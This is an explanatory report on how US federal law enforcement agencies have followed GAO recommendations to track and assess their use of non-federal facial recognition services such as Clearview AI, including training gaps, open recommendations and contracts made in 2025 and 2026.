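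GAO had good reason to stop there, because it had not measured how many crimes the searches helped to solve or how many innocent people they brought under suspicion. It therefore had little evidence for or against a ban. A ban would also have drawbacks. In one case GAO describes, a task force that included ICE staff took an image of a suspect's face from child sexual abuse material and ran it through a facial recognition service. One possible match led to a public social media profile. After further investigation, the task force arrested the man, who pleaded guilty and received 35 years in prison.

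A ban would also need tracking to work. DEA headquarters, for example, could not have enforced a ban on trial accounts it did not know about. But the critics are right that GAO's recommendations put no limit on use, so an agency could implement both and then run ten times as many searches.

### Where the 26 recommendations stand

This table uses the date of the policy, document or statement that GAO relied on, where GAO gives one. The latest updates to the open recommendations are from March 2026.

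| Agency | Track non-federal systems | Assess their risks |
|---|---|---|
| ATF | Partly addressed | Open |
| DEA | Partly addressed | Open |
| Bureau of Diplomatic Security | Implemented (August 2025) | Open |
| FBI | Implemented (August 2022) | Implemented (June 2025) |
| Marshals Service | Implemented (October 2022) | Implemented |
| CBP | Implemented (June 2022) | Implemented (November 2024) |
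| Secret Service | Implemented (January 2022) | Implemented (September 2024) |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) criminal investigators | Implemented (December 2021) | Implemented (October 2022) |
| Postal Inspection Service | Implemented (October 2021) | Implemented (March 2023) |
| Fish and Wildlife Service | Implemented (January 2022) | No longer valid (August 2024) |
| Park Police | Implemented (June 2023) | No longer valid (September 2024) |
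| IRS Criminal Investigation Division | Implemented (December 2022) | No longer valid (May 2024) |
| Capitol Police | Implemented (June 2023) | No longer valid (August 2024) |

In the four "no longer valid" cases, the agencies told GAO that they had no plans to use non-federal facial recognition. The Fish and Wildlife Service, for example, had relied on Clearview AI since July 2020, with two licensed users, but had closed its accounts by August 2023. The Capitol Police said its tracking mechanism had captured no use, which could mean either that nobody ran a search or that nobody recorded one. It also said it would assess the system's risks if officers started using facial recognition again, and the Park Police's policy requires an assessment before any use.

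Under the Bureau of Diplomatic Security's 2025 policy, the chief technology officer will review facial recognition technology, decide whether staff may use it and keep a record of what the office has reviewed. GAO accepted this as a tracking mechanism but is still monitoring whether it will capture facial recognition systems.

### Why ATF and the DEA have not finished

Both agencies say they are waiting for the Justice Department, which set up a working group on facial recognition policy in February 2022. That November, the department expected to have a policy within months. In April 2023, it decided to wait for a National Academy of Sciences study that a presidential order had called for, although it had not yet funded the study.

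In December 2023, the Justice Department issued an interim policy. The policy covers permitted uses, training, privacy and civil liberties, and requires the department to track the facial recognition systems its agencies use. ATF and the DEA later told GAO that work on the final policy was on hold. The DEA paused its own draft policy, and ATF has not written one. Neither agency had assessed the risks of non-federal systems by March 2026.

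This is a weak excuse, because the interim policy already requires tracking. The FBI and the Marshals Service, which belong to the same department, set up their tracking mechanisms in 2022 without waiting for a departmental policy.

Both agencies told GAO that they had stopped using facial recognition services by April 2023, which would make the delay less important. But ATF added that it routinely works with state and local police who may use such services in joint investigations. If ATF asks them to run a search, it still counts as a user under GAO's 2021 definition.

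### What GAO accepted as tracking

GAO let the agencies design their own mechanisms, and the 11 it accepted differ a lot in how much they reveal.

The Secret Service, the Postal Inspection Service and the FDA's investigators log their use of facial recognition. Secret Service staff enter the system's name, its owner and the date in the agency's incident reporting software. Postal inspectors record the system, the date, their own name and the case number. FDA investigators record the system, its owner and how it supported the agency's work. These logs could give an agency a rough idea of how often its staff use each system, but they depend on busy investigators filling them in.

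The Marshals Service and the IRS division require approval in advance. Marshals may use only technology that the agency's lawyers and its investigative division have approved, while the IRS's director of Cyber and Forensic Services must approve every use. Both agencies keep the requests, but these records don't include technology that staff used without asking, which was the problem with the free trials. The Capitol Police requires both approval and a log, and officers must also save a copy of the image they intend to submit.

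CBP's 2022 directive requires staff to tell its privacy office about any technology they use or propose to use that handles personal information, including facial recognition. The office then documents what information the technology collects and how CBP will use it. This is probably the weakest of these mechanisms, because it produces a list of technologies but no record of searches, and it works only if staff realize they have something to report.

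CBP staff had not always realized this before the directive. When CBP reviewed the privacy risks of IntelCenter, a commercial service it began using in 2018, it left out the service's facial recognition and said it would only download data, but users have to upload a photo to run a face search. The new directive helps by naming facial recognition, which the old one did not.

The FBI's mechanism may also have a gap. Staff must coordinate with the bureau's Science and Technology Branch when they procure facial recognition systems, and the branch tracks and evaluates those systems. This requirement may not cover a search that a state police force runs as a favor, since that is arguably not procurement.

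### What the 2023 audit found

GAO's 2023 report partly tests these fixes. It covers seven of the 14 agencies (ATF, CBP, the DEA, the FBI, ICE, the Marshals Service and the Secret Service) and only their use of facial recognition services. It counts searches from October 2019 to March 2022, before most of the tracking mechanisms existed, but follows the agencies' training and privacy reviews until April 2023.

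Six of the seven agencies ran about 63,000 searches in those two and a half years, or 69 a day. They ran about 60,000 of these searches before they required any training in facial recognition. The number of people they searched for is probably smaller, since GAO counted repeat searches of the same photo separately. But the search total is an undercount, because the FBI could not account for all its searches on two services and CBP could not provide any figure.

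The FBI offered a 24-hour course on comparing faces. Of the 196 FBI staff who had accessed Clearview AI, ten had completed training. The bureau recommended the course but did not require it, yet FBI officials had told its AI Ethics Council that the course was mandatory for one unit's staff. The council approved the unit's use of Clearview AI partly for that reason.

In August 2022, the FBI issued a directive that GAO accepted as the bureau's tracking mechanism. The FBI's training records date from the following month, so an agency can meet GAO's standard for tracking while almost none of its users have training. The FBI made training compulsory in December 2023.

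ICE required training, but 15 of its 106 Clearview AI users had searched before completing it. Eleven completed it later, and four still had not by the end of March 2022. ICE officials told GAO they had not known that staff were searching without the training. Since June 2024, ICE has checked each year that everyone with an account has completed it.

The Marshals Service had Clearview AI suspend the accounts of staff who did not need them, which cut the number of active accounts from 103 to three. All three remaining users had completed the required training by February 2023.

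GAO closed its tracking recommendation to CBP as implemented, yet reported in 2023 that CBP could not say how many face searches its staff had run. These findings are consistent because the recommendation was about which systems employees used, not how often they used them. CBP knew that its staff had two services with facial recognition, IntelCenter and Marinus Analytics, but neither CBP nor the companies had counted the searches. The period GAO examined also ended three months before CBP issued its tracking directive.

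GAO therefore made a separate recommendation that CBP find out how much its staff used such services. According to GAO, CBP's Office of Field Operations let both services expire at the end of fiscal year 2023, told staff to stop using such services and created a training course for any future users. GAO closed the recommendation as implemented, although CBP seems never to have found out how many searches its staff had run.

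That was one of ten recommendations in the 2023 report. GAO has closed seven as implemented, and three remain open:

- The Justice Department should complete the privacy reviews that its agencies still owe for the services they use.
- The Justice Department should also evaluate how well its agencies follow its privacy rules for these services, and fix any problems.
- The Department of Homeland Security should complete its own agencies' outstanding privacy reviews.

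In January 2026 the Justice Department gave GAO no date for finishing either of its two.

### Commercial services in 2025 and 2026

Agencies have continued to use commercial facial recognition, and some have expanded their use. The FBI's June 2025 risk assessments cover several commercial systems. ICE contracted with Clearview AI in September 2025 to help its investigators identify, locate and arrest suspects, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported ICE contracts with Clearview AI for facial recognition technology*. Clearview AI now advertises more than 60 billion images, about 20 times the figure it gave GAO for the 2021 report.

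CBP bought Clearview AI licenses less than two years after it let its earlier services expire. In June 2025 it placed orders of $30,000 and $15,000 for Border Patrol sectors in Spokane and Yuma, according to Biometric Update's *CBP embeds Clearview AI into tactical targeting operations*. In February 2026 it agreed to a $225,000 contract that included 15 licenses for its National Targeting Center and Border Patrol intelligence units. The Office of Field Operations' instruction to stop may never have applied to the Border Patrol, which is separate from that office.

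Under the 2026 contract, Clearview AI must send CBP a monthly report on each user, including the total number of searches, so CBP should be able to count its searches, which it could not do on the earlier services. It is less clear whether CBP has assessed the risks of using Clearview AI. Biometric Update found no published privacy impact assessment specific to the service, though CBP may have done an initial review, which agencies do not usually publish. GAO closed its recommendation that CBP assess risks in response to a 2024 assessment of two commercial systems. That assessment predates these purchases, so the closure is not evidence that CBP has assessed Clearview AI.

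Outsiders may also find it harder to check whether the Department of Homeland Security follows its own rules on facial recognition. GAO said that after its 2023 report, the department adopted a department-wide policy that limited the use of facial recognition and covered privacy, civil rights and testing. Biometric Update's *Trump administration expands facial recognition while erasing oversight policy* reported that the department has since removed the policy from its public website, though this does not necessarily mean the policy was revoked.

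The Bureau of Indian Affairs has started using facial recognition since GAO's survey. Its Office of Justice Services, one of the 42 agencies GAO surveyed, reported neither owning nor using the technology. In May 2024, Interior Department officials told GAO that the department had recommended a moratorium on facial recognition while it wrote guidance, and had received assurances that none of its law enforcement agencies were using it.

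The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Adapted Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) lists Clearview AI as "Operational" at the bureau and gives January 23, 2026, as the date of submission for review. If the bureau was already using the service then, it began before the department had finished reviewing the privacy risks. Will reported that in September 2026 the department announced plans to buy six Clearview AI accounts for cases of missing and murdered Indigenous people, human trafficking and internet crimes against children.

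Interior's 2024 assurance may have been accurate at the time, since the bureau could have started later, but it no longer is. According to the bureau's privacy assessment, staff have individual logins and must verify any lead before acting on it, but Interior receives no usage reports from Clearview AI. CBP's contract requires those reports every month. GAO made its tracking recommendations only to agencies that reported using non-federal systems in its survey, so none applies to the bureau.
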